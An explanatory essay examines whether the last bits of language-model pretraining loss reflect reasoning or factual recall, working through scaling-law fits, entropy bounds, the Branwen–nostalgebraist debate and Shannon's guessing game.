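# Do the last bits of language-model loss encode the hardest reasoning?

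## What the loss measures and what can be left in it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word, given the text before it. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probabilities of the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. The loss is the average of minus the log of those probabilities, so it falls as the model's predictions improve. Bigger models with more training text reach lower loss, and the decline is regular enough for researchers to fit curves to it.

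It is also slow, and people disagree about what a strong model still has to gain. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay that models learn spelling, grammar and common facts early, so the remaining error comes from text that only inference, planning and a model of the world can predict. Others think that what remains, and what scale improves, is mostly names, numbers, rare facts and noise.

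### Scoring one sentence

In this example, a model has seen "Einstein" and has to predict the rest of the sentence "Einstein, born in 1879, turned 26 in 1905." Each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, though real tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) often split numbers into pieces. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
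| , | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| born | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 1879 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| turned | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 26 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1905 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 13.96 nats over ten tokens, or 1.40 nats per token. About half the total falls on "turned" and "26", where the model had to predict what the writer would choose to say.

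The loss, technically called cross-entropy, is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the same loss is 2.01 bits per token. The ten tokens contain 34 characters, including spaces, so the loss is 0.59 bits per character. The loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. Here the perplexity is 4.04, so the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

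### The fitted law

The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the cost of having a model of finite size, and the term with D is the cost of finite training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The constant E would be left over even then, and is the irreducible loss. Everything above it is reducible loss.

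Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot, fitted the same formula and got different constants.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original team had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, and this made their optimizer stop too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. (The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which made the published version worse still; the table has the unrounded value.)

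The change matters here because it moves the line between reducible and irreducible loss. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.92 nats per token, of which 0.23 is reducible. The refit gives 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. A better fit to much the same data thus lowers the estimate of how much loss scale can remove by nearly a third.

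The refit constants are also uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the Besiroglu reconstruction, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, but on synthetic data the estimates from two fits within one percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. The law also predicts large models' losses less accurately as the gap in compute widens, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

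The uncertainty is about as bad for current models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated the floor for web text from August 2026, using loss per byte (a byte is roughly one English character). Their central estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The best model they measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, scored 0.334. The last bits, meaning the reducible loss that a strong model has yet to remove, might therefore be 5 percent of that model's loss at the central estimate, or 22 percent at the low end of the range. At the high end they are zero, but only because the researchers capped the range at that model's score. The fit alone would have allowed a floor of 0.352, and an existing model has already scored below that.

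Researchers at Epoch AI also used the 2022 constants to forecast an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could substitute for human researchers, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked there. Any such forecast has to convert loss into ability, and the conversion depends heavily on whether the next reduction of a few hundredths of a nat comes from better inference or from better recall of facts such as birth dates.

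### Why E need not be the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A coin shows what this would mean. If a document records tosses of a fair coin, no predictor can average less than 0.693 nats per toss. That is the entropy of the tosses. A model that expects heads 60 percent of the time averages 0.714, and the extra 0.02 is its penalty for holding the wrong probabilities, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any source of text, a model's expected loss is exactly the sum of these two parts:

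$$L = H(\text{text}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{text} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) applied this identity to fitted curves, taking the irreducible loss as an estimate of the entropy and the reducible loss as an estimate of the divergence. This requires assuming, as they stated, that with unlimited data an infinitely large transformer (the standard network design for language models) could model the distribution exactly. They estimated the irreducible loss for images, video and mathematics problems, but could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with the largest models of the time.

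E should not be equated with entropy, partly because there is no single "natural text". *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and found an E of about 1.87. Differences between kinds of text are much larger. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.667 on general web pages and 1.111 on a set of machine-generated mathematics questions. The mathematics questions contain arbitrary numbers, which nobody could guess, and answers, which anyone could work out, and the total doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each.

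The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Byte Language Models* that a reversible tokenizer leaves the total information in a text unchanged, so finer tokens spread the same total over more predictions and lower the loss per token. In a model that predicts one byte at a time, they found that the loss was spread unevenly, with almost none on many bytes and large losses near the boundaries of word-like chunks. For images, Henighan and colleagues found that the floor also fell when each image was encoded as more tokens, from 3.99 nats per token with 256 tokens to 3.07 with 1,024.

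The usual remedy is to divide the loss by bytes instead of tokens. This helps, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that loss per byte still depends on the tokenizer. For an untrained model that gives every token the same probability, loss per byte varies with vocabulary size and is lowest near 24,000 tokens on English web text. The paper also compares models that have the same layers and were trained on the same documents but use different tokenizers. Their loss per byte on a benchmark's own text had a correlation of only −0.30 with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Small differences in loss are safest to interpret when the tokenizer and the test text stay the same.

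The loss floor may also be higher for models that see a few thousand tokens than for models that see a whole book, because seeing more of the preceding text can never raise the entropy of the next token. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on this point.

The last reason bears most directly on reasoning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power. A good pseudorandom generator produces its output from a short program and a short secret key, but without the key, no one with realistic computing resources can predict that output any better than coin tosses. Ordinary text can contain milder versions of this. For example, a page might print the product of two enormous primes and then the primes themselves, smaller one first. Given the product, the entropy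 of what follows is zero, but no practical model would predict it. A fitted E can therefore be higher than the true entropy, and some of the loss counted as irreducible may come from inference that is too long for the model to carry out before it has to predict. The same caution applies to comparisons between E and older estimates of the entropy of English.

### Noise, factual detail and inference

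The Einstein sentence contains one token of each kind that matters to the dispute. "1879" is a factual-detail token, because nothing in the context implies it and a model can predict it only if it has stored it. "1905" is an inference token, because a reader who knows the birth year and the age can add them. "26" is mostly noise, since the writer could have picked almost any age. Finzi and colleagues give a purer example of noise, configuration files full of randomly generated keys and hashes.

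Real tokens are less clear-cut than this. Einstein published several famous papers in 1905, so a model might produce "1905" from a stored association without doing the addition. And "26" is partly predictable, because biographers mention the age of 26 more often than the age of 3. Learning those odds lowers the loss. Only the variation that remains once the odds are right is strictly noise.

That scatter can easily make up most of the total. With the refitted constants, E is 92 percent of the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size. Most of a language model's loss is therefore probably noise, but that doesn't settle anything about scale, because noise adds the same amount to every model's loss on the same text. If a large model has lower loss than a small one on that text, the difference has to come from something the large model has learned or can infer. The open question is how much of the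 reducible loss comes from factual detail and how much from inference. A remainder consists of tiny improvements on ordinary words and belongs clearly to neither.

Separating noise from lack of knowledge is hard in practice because nobody has the true probabilities. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model as a stand-in. They counted a small model's uncertainty about the next token as lack of knowledge if the large model was confident, and as noise-like if both were unsure. As they acknowledge, the second label also covers tokens that the large model had not learned yet, and these are the tokens that matter for a question about the last bits. The method also doesn't distinguish stored facts from worked-out answers.

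### Two claims that can come apart

People who argue that the last bits encode reasoning tend to conflate two claims. The share claim is that most of the remaining reducible loss falls on inference tokens. The value claim is that the loss on those tokens, however small, matters most for what a model can do.

An invented example separates them. Take 1,000 tokens of text and two models, one larger than the other.

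| Tokens | Gain on each (nats) | Total gain (nats) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 names and numbers | 0.4 | 20.00 | 58% |
| 5 inference tokens | 1.0 | 5.00 | 15% |
| 945 others | 0.01 | 9.45 | 27% |

The average gain is 0.034 nats per token. The refitted law predicts the same gain from doubling both the parameters and the training data of a model like Chinchilla, so the size is realistic even though the split is made up. Most of the gain comes from names and numbers, so anyone who looked only at where the loss fell would conclude that the larger model was mainly better at trivia.

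But a gain of one nat makes each inference token e times, or about 2.7 times, as probable. If the five tokens are successive steps in one argument and each started at 30 percent, each is now at about 82 percent. The chance of getting all five right has risen from roughly 1 in 400 to better than 1 in 3. This example, with a share of 15 percent, is the most favourable case for the value claim.

Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in an AI newsletter, applies similar arithmetic to long tasks. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any error ruins it, reliability of 99.9 percent per step gives a 37 percent chance of success, and 99.99 percent gives 90 percent. The difference in loss between the two is less than a thousandth of a nat per step. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one. Both assumptions are doubtful for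 real work, but the calculation shows how a tiny difference in loss can mean a large difference in success on long tasks.

Henighan and colleagues based a similar idea on experiments. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the original loss had nearly levelled off. They suggested that important meaning might lie in the "last few bits". Their evidence was limited to images and did not involve reasoning in any strong sense.

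The share claim could also be true while the value claim is doubtful. Most of the remaining loss could fall on tokens that require inference, such as the name of whichever of two characters in a novel is about to speak, but learning to predict them might not make a model much better at science or programming. Loss measurements can test the share claim, at least in principle, but testing the value claim requires evidence about what models with lower loss can do.

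### What remains and what the next increase removes

The share claim is about the loss that remains, but experiments mostly measure the loss that disappears between one model and a bigger one. With the refitted constants, a model of Chinchilla's size has 0.157 nats per token of reducible loss. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the compute, would remove 0.088 of that and leave 0.069.

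These two portions need not have the same make-up. If inference tokens are the hardest to learn, the next hundredfold increase might mostly improve predictions of names and dates, leaving inference as a growing share of the remaining 0.069 nats. Measuring the gain would then not show how much reasoning was left. The reverse is also possible, because useful kinds of inference recur across many documents and obscure names do not. Larger models might learn the learnable inference first and leave a long tail of facts that each appear once or twice.

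Researchers can examine part of a small model's remaining loss directly by checking which tokens a larger model predicts better. The strongest model has no larger one to compare it with, so researchers can only describe its last bits by extrapolating from the gains between smaller models or relying on a theory of the order in which models learn things.

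## The 2020 argument and the first detailed objection

Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Given a few examples in its prompt (the text a user supplies for it to continue), GPT-3 could unscramble words or add three-digit numbers, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen wanted to explain why prediction would produce these abilities.

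The explanation is that stories and arguments depend on logic, cause and effect, and what people know and want, so a perfect predictor of such text would need some grasp of all of these. Actual models first learn whatever is easiest and most common.

### From 8 bits to 0.7

Branwen traces the fall in loss in bits per character. The figures are only illustrative and come from watching small networks that predicted text one character at a time.

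| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| under 3 | Which words tend to appear near one another |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to mean something |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, a few human-sounding sentences in a row |
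| 0.7 | What a person brings to the same task |

A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to all 256 values of a byte, so its loss is log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. Learning letter frequencies removes about three of those bits very quickly, because every character in the training text is evidence about them. Words take longer to learn because there are thousands of them and most are rare. The model then learns associations between words. For instance, "Washington" is more likely once "Jefferson" has appeared, so the model can put some probability on a "W" and, if the "W" appears, nearly all its probability on the letters that complete the name.

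At about 2 bits the model can produce "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it may also produce the reverse. Around this point it starts to outperform n-gram models, which count how often short sequences occur. An n-gram model can store longer and longer sequences, but it has no general way to close open brackets.

On these figures, a model's loss falls by 6 of the 7.3 bits between random guessing and human performance before its sentences make sense. After that, each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes more training than the last.

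This doesn't explain why a network would learn the hard regularities when it could lower its loss by memorizing more text. Branwen answers that memorizing lowers the loss sooner but eventually takes up too much of the network's capacity. For example, a network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method for addition would occupy, and for a while the stored sums would predict the training text just as well. But a web-sized dataset contains far more sums than that, so at some point the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them all, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly during training.

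By the same reasoning, a model may have no better option than to memorize the answers when a kind of problem comes up only a few times in the training text, an awkward consequence that Branwen accepts. General methods help only with problems that somewhat resemble one another, so even on this account, the rarest part of what remains to be learned consists of facts.

Branwen's figure of 0.7 for people falls within the range that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 from people guessing letters. Branwen puts the gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits and attributes it to everything that models get wrong. Examples include predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, writing a character as dead in one paragraph and alive in another, and failing to follow the motives of a dozen schemers at a dinner party.

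In 2011, Collobert and colleagues asked in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* whether a network could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from only 0.2 bits per character, the gap between people and simple n-gram models. Branwen quotes a shortened version of the passage that omits the human figure used to calculate this gap. That figure was 1.25 bits or more, from a 1978 gambling experiment, and the best n-gram model mentioned in the passage reached 1.46. With a human figure of 0.7, the gap would be 0.76 bits.

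Collobert and colleagues complained that a few very frequent phrases largely determine the value of the cross-entropy. They thought the valuable part of the signal was too faint to learn from, so they trained their network to rank real text above corrupted text instead of minimizing cross-entropy. Branwen agreed that this part was faint but thought a large enough model would learn from it.

### The cost of a wrong pronoun

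Branwen gives the example of a sentence about someone called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". One model has learned that Janelle is usually a woman's name and always predicts "she". Another picks between "he" and "she" at random, so it gives the right word a probability of one half, which adds one bit of loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference in loss is 1/73, or 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it barely changes the average loss.

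Even 0.014 is too high, because most sentences contain no pronoun that needs matching to a name. If one appeared every thousand characters, the difference would be 0.001 bits per character. Branwen puts errors of sense, such as the character who is both dead and alive, at under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, which is less than one bit in about 1,700 words.

Taken literally, these figures count against the share claim. If each kind of error of sense adds less than 0.0001 bits per character, it takes more than 4,000 kinds to fill a gap of 0.4. There may well be thousands of kinds, but facts would fill the gap much faster. A single surname to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits to a newspaper article's total loss, and an article can easily contain several such names.

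The essay mainly argues for the value claim. It concludes that "the final few bits are the most valuable bits", then draws an analogy with human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea or walk down a flight of stairs, and such actions make up most of a life. People differ in how they make rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put somebody in prison. A tiny improvement in the average quality of decisions could therefore matter enormously if it fell on the right ones.

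Later readers often turn this into the share claim. The mistake is easy to make because the essay describes the whole gap as if it consisted of failures of understanding, and readers can easily forget the arithmetic about pronouns. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever avoided it in the best-known restatement of the argument, which he gave in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. He described a model that has read a detective novel up to the line where the detective names the culprit. Predicting the name well requires following the plot. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that has solved the case has a loss 3.3 bits lower on the name than one that guesses. Averaged over a novel of 80,000 words, that is about seven millionths of a bit per character.

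### Doubts, and GPT-3 as the test

Branwen did not find the argument convincing on its own and compared it to a magic trick. Many methods can solve every problem in theory but need impossibly large computers to do it, and pretraining might have been another. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, models many orders of magnitude larger, or a different kind of network. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also raises a doubt worded almost identically to the rival view, that a model might use all its capacity on "more and more literal data and facts" and never learn anything deeper.

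GPT-3 persuaded Branwen. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen called it "the crucial test", because so large an increase in scale should have produced nothing impressive if the idea had been wrong.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, raised the same worry, that the falling loss might reflect only "spurious details of our training corpus". To address it, the researchers tested models of eight sizes on dozens of tasks, and the larger models did better on most of them. The gains were therefore useful, but the results don't show whether lower loss reflects more factual knowledge or better reasoning, because GPT-3 improved at both. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64 percent correctly with no examples. Accuracy rose so smoothly with size that the researchers took this as a sign that larger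 models absorb more knowledge. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

### A mix-up of units

The essay also compares the two models' losses, but the comparison contains a mistake. Branwen converted GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on web text to a loss of log₂ 10 = 3.32. For GPT-3, he used a formula from Brown and colleagues, 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 had cut the loss by about half.

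But 3.32 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. Henighan and colleagues, who included several of GPT-3's developers, list the same law as (C/3.47×10⁸)^−0.048, which equals 2.57 × C^−0.048, and give the unit as nats per token. For GPT-2, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures loss in nats, and its fitted curve gives 2.30 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. That matches the natural logarithm of 10, which is 3.32 bits converted to nats.

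| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| Branwen's hypothetical GPT-4 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 0.43 |

The last column is approximate. It assumes 4.2 characters per token, the ratio in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used.

The loss therefore fell by 25 percent, not 50. Even this figure comes from losses on different texts, since Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's loss on text held out from its own training mix. On Penn Treebank, an older text on which both models were tested, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, which corresponds to a 16 percent drop in loss.

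The correction helps the essay in one way. The next thousandfold increase in compute is predicted to lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, a drop of 28 percent, which is slightly more than the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Branwen had made it look like a smaller step than the last one by asking what "another ~30% improvement" would bring if a 50 percent improvement had brought so much. All of GPT-3's new abilities also came with a smaller fall in loss than Branwen thought, so each percent was worth more.

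GPT-3's loss is a problem for the human benchmark, because at about 0.60 bits per character it was already below the 0.7 that Branwen credits to people. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports a similar figure from direct measurement, 0.624 bits per byte on OpenWebText2, a public dataset modelled on GPT-2's training text. Branwen had asked how anyone could deny that a model below 0.7 understood everything, provided its predictions were as good as a person's on every text. GPT-3 scored below 0.7 and plainly didn't understand everything. The "missing" 0.4 bits apply to the older and smaller networks used in the illustration, and an average of 0.7 on one text does not show that a model has human ability on another.

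Branwen also guessed, in a note, that people's loss was about half of GPT-3's, and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match them. The units don't affect this estimate, since it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The formula's lack of an irreducible term is a bigger problem, because without one it predicts that enough compute will halve any loss. Later fits suggest that most of the loss is noise, in which case no amount of compute could halve it.

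Average loss may be the wrong measure. LAMBADA is a set of passages in which predicting the last word requires reading the whole paragraph. GPT-2's perplexity on those words was 8.63, and GPT-3's, with no examples in the prompt, was 3.00. Loss therefore fell by 1.06 nats per word, or 49 percent, compared with 0.56 nats per word on Penn Treebank. The gain was almost twice as large on words that depend on distant context, which supports Branwen's case better than the supposed halving did. This evidence is limited because keeping track of a paragraph is a modest kind of inference and some of the passages had leaked into GPT-3's training text, though Brown and colleagues judged the leak's effect negligible.

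### Four steps, three accepted

The first detailed objection came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who signs posts as nost. In 2021 nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, split the argument into four steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, with no new ideas needed.
2. It could go on falling until only the noise in text remains.
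3. A model at that point would have a large share of all human abilities, because text contains traces of nearly all of them. To predict a textbook on étale cohomology (a branch of advanced geometry), for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. Models become smarter quickly enough along the way for the first three steps to matter in practice.

The blogger accepted everything except the claim about speed. Getting a noticeably smarter model might take ten times the compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times, and the first three steps don't determine which. In the worst case, most of the abilities people want would appear only in the last reduction in loss before the floor, which would be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it.

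The value claim then counts against Branwen's argument, because if the last bits are the most valuable, a model gets the valuable part last. By a rough calculation with the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of Chinchilla's size would need about 10¹⁵ times as much compute to come within a ten-thousandth of a bit per character of the floor. If all the wanted abilities lay within that last ten-thousandth, nobody would reach them by scaling.

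But an ability that lowers loss only slightly is not necessarily learned late. Matching pronouns to names lowers loss by a hundredth of a bit or less, and in Branwen's account of the descent, a model learns it while its loss is still well above the human level. The sliver is out of reach only if the abilities in it both lower loss very little and are learned last. Branwen's examples support the first condition but provide little evidence about the second, which depends on learning time (the point in training, or in data or model size, at which the loss on a token drops most).

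nost planned but never wrote a section giving a possible reason for abilities to come last. The plan cites a 2020 suggestion by Sharma and Kaplan that the patterns in text might be shaped like a pancake, broad in a few dimensions and very thin in many others. A model would learn the broad dimensions first, and further gains would then have to come from the thin ones. Because the rate of improvement depends on the number of dimensions, scaling would slow down just as the model reached the structure that mattered most. Neither Branwen nor nost had data to test this.

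The case for fast progress therefore rested on one observation, that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. nost quoted Branwen's figure of a 50 percent drop in loss without correcting it, but disputed the evidence about ability. A larger model that does better on a prompt may be better at the task, or only better at guessing which task the user has in mind. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on examples of each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed or its additional size had helped very little, and nobody could tell which from the published scores.

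One of the blogger's own checks concerned apparent stages of learning. Henighan and colleagues had asked models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Small models named George Washington both times, and only models with around 3 billion parameters got the order right. The blogger gave GPT-2 models a plain list of presidents with dates and looked at the probabilities they gave each next name. Even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. The apparently sudden improvement was partly a gradual rise in probability that the original test could not detect.

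### Passable at everything

nost also argued from the shape of the loss. Minus the log of a probability is a convex function, steep where the probability is low and nearly flat where it is high. Raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 percent saves a full bit. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent saves 0.03 bits, and from 98 to 99 percent only 0.015. Training on this loss therefore rewards a model most for repairing its worst predictions. As models grow, the blogger argued, they become passable at everything as early as they can, and excellent at nothing until much later.

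This explains why small models could already do a little of almost everything, as many users noticed. It also gives a reason to expect slow progress on hard reasoning, because going from usually right to almost always right reduces the loss so little. It is less convincing as a general law. The loss counts each token as often as it occurs, so a model can stay hopeless at a rare kind of text while barely raising its average loss. A given amount of capacity may also improve one skill greatly and another not at all, which cannot be seen from the loss curve alone.

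The blogger's main example was a GPT-3 sample that starts as an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film. In the plot summary, Dumbledore dies and is then alive in the hospital wing, and the text abruptly becomes a cheerful review. Branwen had estimated that this kind of error accounts for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Both writers expected larger models to make it less often, but the blogger added that the text would be just as senseless when they did. The blogger used this to explain why Brown and colleagues found that people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones only 52 percent of the time. On this account, most of the articles contained nothing to show that a model wrote them, while a few contained obvious errors.

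### Long chains of tokens

Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied in a comment under the post that smooth gains on single tokens can produce sudden gains on whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one error ruins it, as in the 1,000-step example from Interconnects.

| Chance that a token is acceptable | Loss per token in bits | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.00003 |
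| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.90 |

The first and last columns show the arithmetic from the comment. The middle column adds the loss for the simplest case, in which only one token is acceptable at each step. Raising that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by just 0.013 bits per token, but the task goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

This answers the point about convexity. Training rewards the final improvements very little, but users may value them a great deal. In experiments that janus described, larger models improved steadily at answering mathematics problems in a single step and dramatically at solving them in several.

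The blogger had not considered the argument before and largely accepted it, but added that compounding produces a jump only where the chance of success per step moves through a critical range, such as 0.9 to 0.999, between one model and the next. Writing a page of ordinary prose also takes hundreds of tokens, but its quality improves smoothly with scale, partly because an odd word choice does not usually ruin a page and partly because even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. Every long task must pass through the critical range at some scale, though not necessarily one that anyone can afford. The blogger thought compounding might explain why GPT-3's arithmetic had seemed to appear suddenly, if a model carries out the steps of a sum in successive layers.

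Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also made the point without numbers, saying that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. He suspected that many abilities that seem to emerge suddenly are gains in reliability, not in intelligence.

A reader of Lambert's essay questioned the assumption that errors are independent. A 1 percent error rate could mean that every step carries a small random risk, in which case all 100 steps succeed 37 percent of the time and a second attempt may work. It could also mean that 99 steps are easy and the hundredth requires something the model cannot do. The model then fails every time, and a slightly lower average loss will help only if the reduction comes from that step. The value claim therefore depends on loss falling at the difficult steps, which the average does not show.

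### Compressed memory

In replies to janus, nost accepted the arithmetic but doubted that larger models were learning to reason. Someone who cannot follow Grothendieck's foundational treatise on algebraic geometry cannot summarize it, but can still shrink the file with an ordinary compression program. Similarly, nost suspected that language models properly learn only spelling, syntax and other simple regularities, use these to store an enormous number of passages in compressed form, and predict new text by averaging over the passages it resembles. As its memory grew, such a model would seem to reason in more and more situations without having learned any general method.

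The two writers disagreed about what GPT-3's results on a sorting task meant. In tests by janus, GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 percent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 percent when it gave ten examples, and 76 percent when it imitated Python documentation. The blogger argued that a model with a real sorting method would not depend so heavily on the wording, and that GPT-3 had probably learned from many programming tutorials that show a short list before and after sorting.

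That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the blogger's earlier point that prompts understate what a model can do. If GPT-3 often failed to recognize the task, the 28 percent is weak evidence about whether it could sort. Researchers would need lists much longer than any in a tutorial, or control over the training text, to tell a stored average from a working method.

### How the forecasts fared

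In 2021 the blogger predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate most routine work with language, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. The blogger also expected their abstract reasoning to remain weak compared with their other abilities, and to lead to little.

The first prediction held up well, but the one about reasoning was wrong, because systems built on language models now do research-level mathematics and long programming jobs. The blogger had begun to retreat before publishing the draft, writing in notes from November 2021 that they no longer fully endorsed it. The notes also mention early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied and often very hard tasks. Of four examples the project had shown, performance improved smoothly with model size on two and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on the other two.

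This doesn't establish that the last bits encode reasoning, because developers changed more than the loss. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out to be right, and let them work through problems at length in writing before they answer. The blogger had more or less described the missing part in a reply to janus, which said that people reason by producing many candidate thoughts and then stopping to reject most of them, whereas GPT-3 had to build on every token it had already produced. This was no objection for janus, who thought GPT-3 only had to be the seed of a larger system.

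Branwen had expected something similar, imagining in *The Scaling Hypothesis* a much larger pretrained model as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, including coding. A note Branwen added in 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." If pretraining had taught models only facts and style, it is hard to see what reinforcement learning could have built on. But the later successes don't show how much of the reasoning came from the last few hundredths of a nat and how much from the training that followed. Models that improved mainly through more pretraining, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, provide a cleaner test.

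## Where models out-predict people

When researchers compared people with modern language models at predicting ordinary web text in 2022, even very small models did better than the people. Branwen treated the gap between a model's loss and a person's as a measure of missing understanding, which assumes that people predict text better than models do, and that they do so because they understand it. This is an old assumption. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, called predicting text as well as a human "equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem".

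### Shannon's guessing game

The human benchmark goes back to a game in Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. A player sees the start of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character, which can be any of 26 letters or a space. The player keeps guessing until they find the right character, then moves on to the next one. In one passage of 102 characters, the player's first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

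The list of guess numbers contains as much information as the passage itself, because an identical twin who always guessed in the same order could turn the numbers back into text. Shannon could therefore estimate the entropy of English from how often each number came up. If q_i is the share of characters that took i guesses, the entropy F of the next character lies between two bounds:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

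The formula gives two bounds because the number of guesses doesn't show how sure the player was. Suppose a player gets 80 percent of characters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If every character was an 80–20 choice between two letters, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. If 60 percent of the characters were certain and the other 40 percent were coin tosses between two letters, it is 0.40 bits. Both cases produce the same record of guesses, for which the formula gives a lower bound of 0.40 and an upper bound of 0.72.

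Shannon took the samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With 100 preceding characters, the player's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These bounds are rough, partly because there were so few samples. The upper bound rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the known text grew from five letters to six, although extra context cannot raise the true value. The proof of the lower bound also assumes a perfect guesser, but Shannon thought, after some rough calculations, that the bound still held for a human one.

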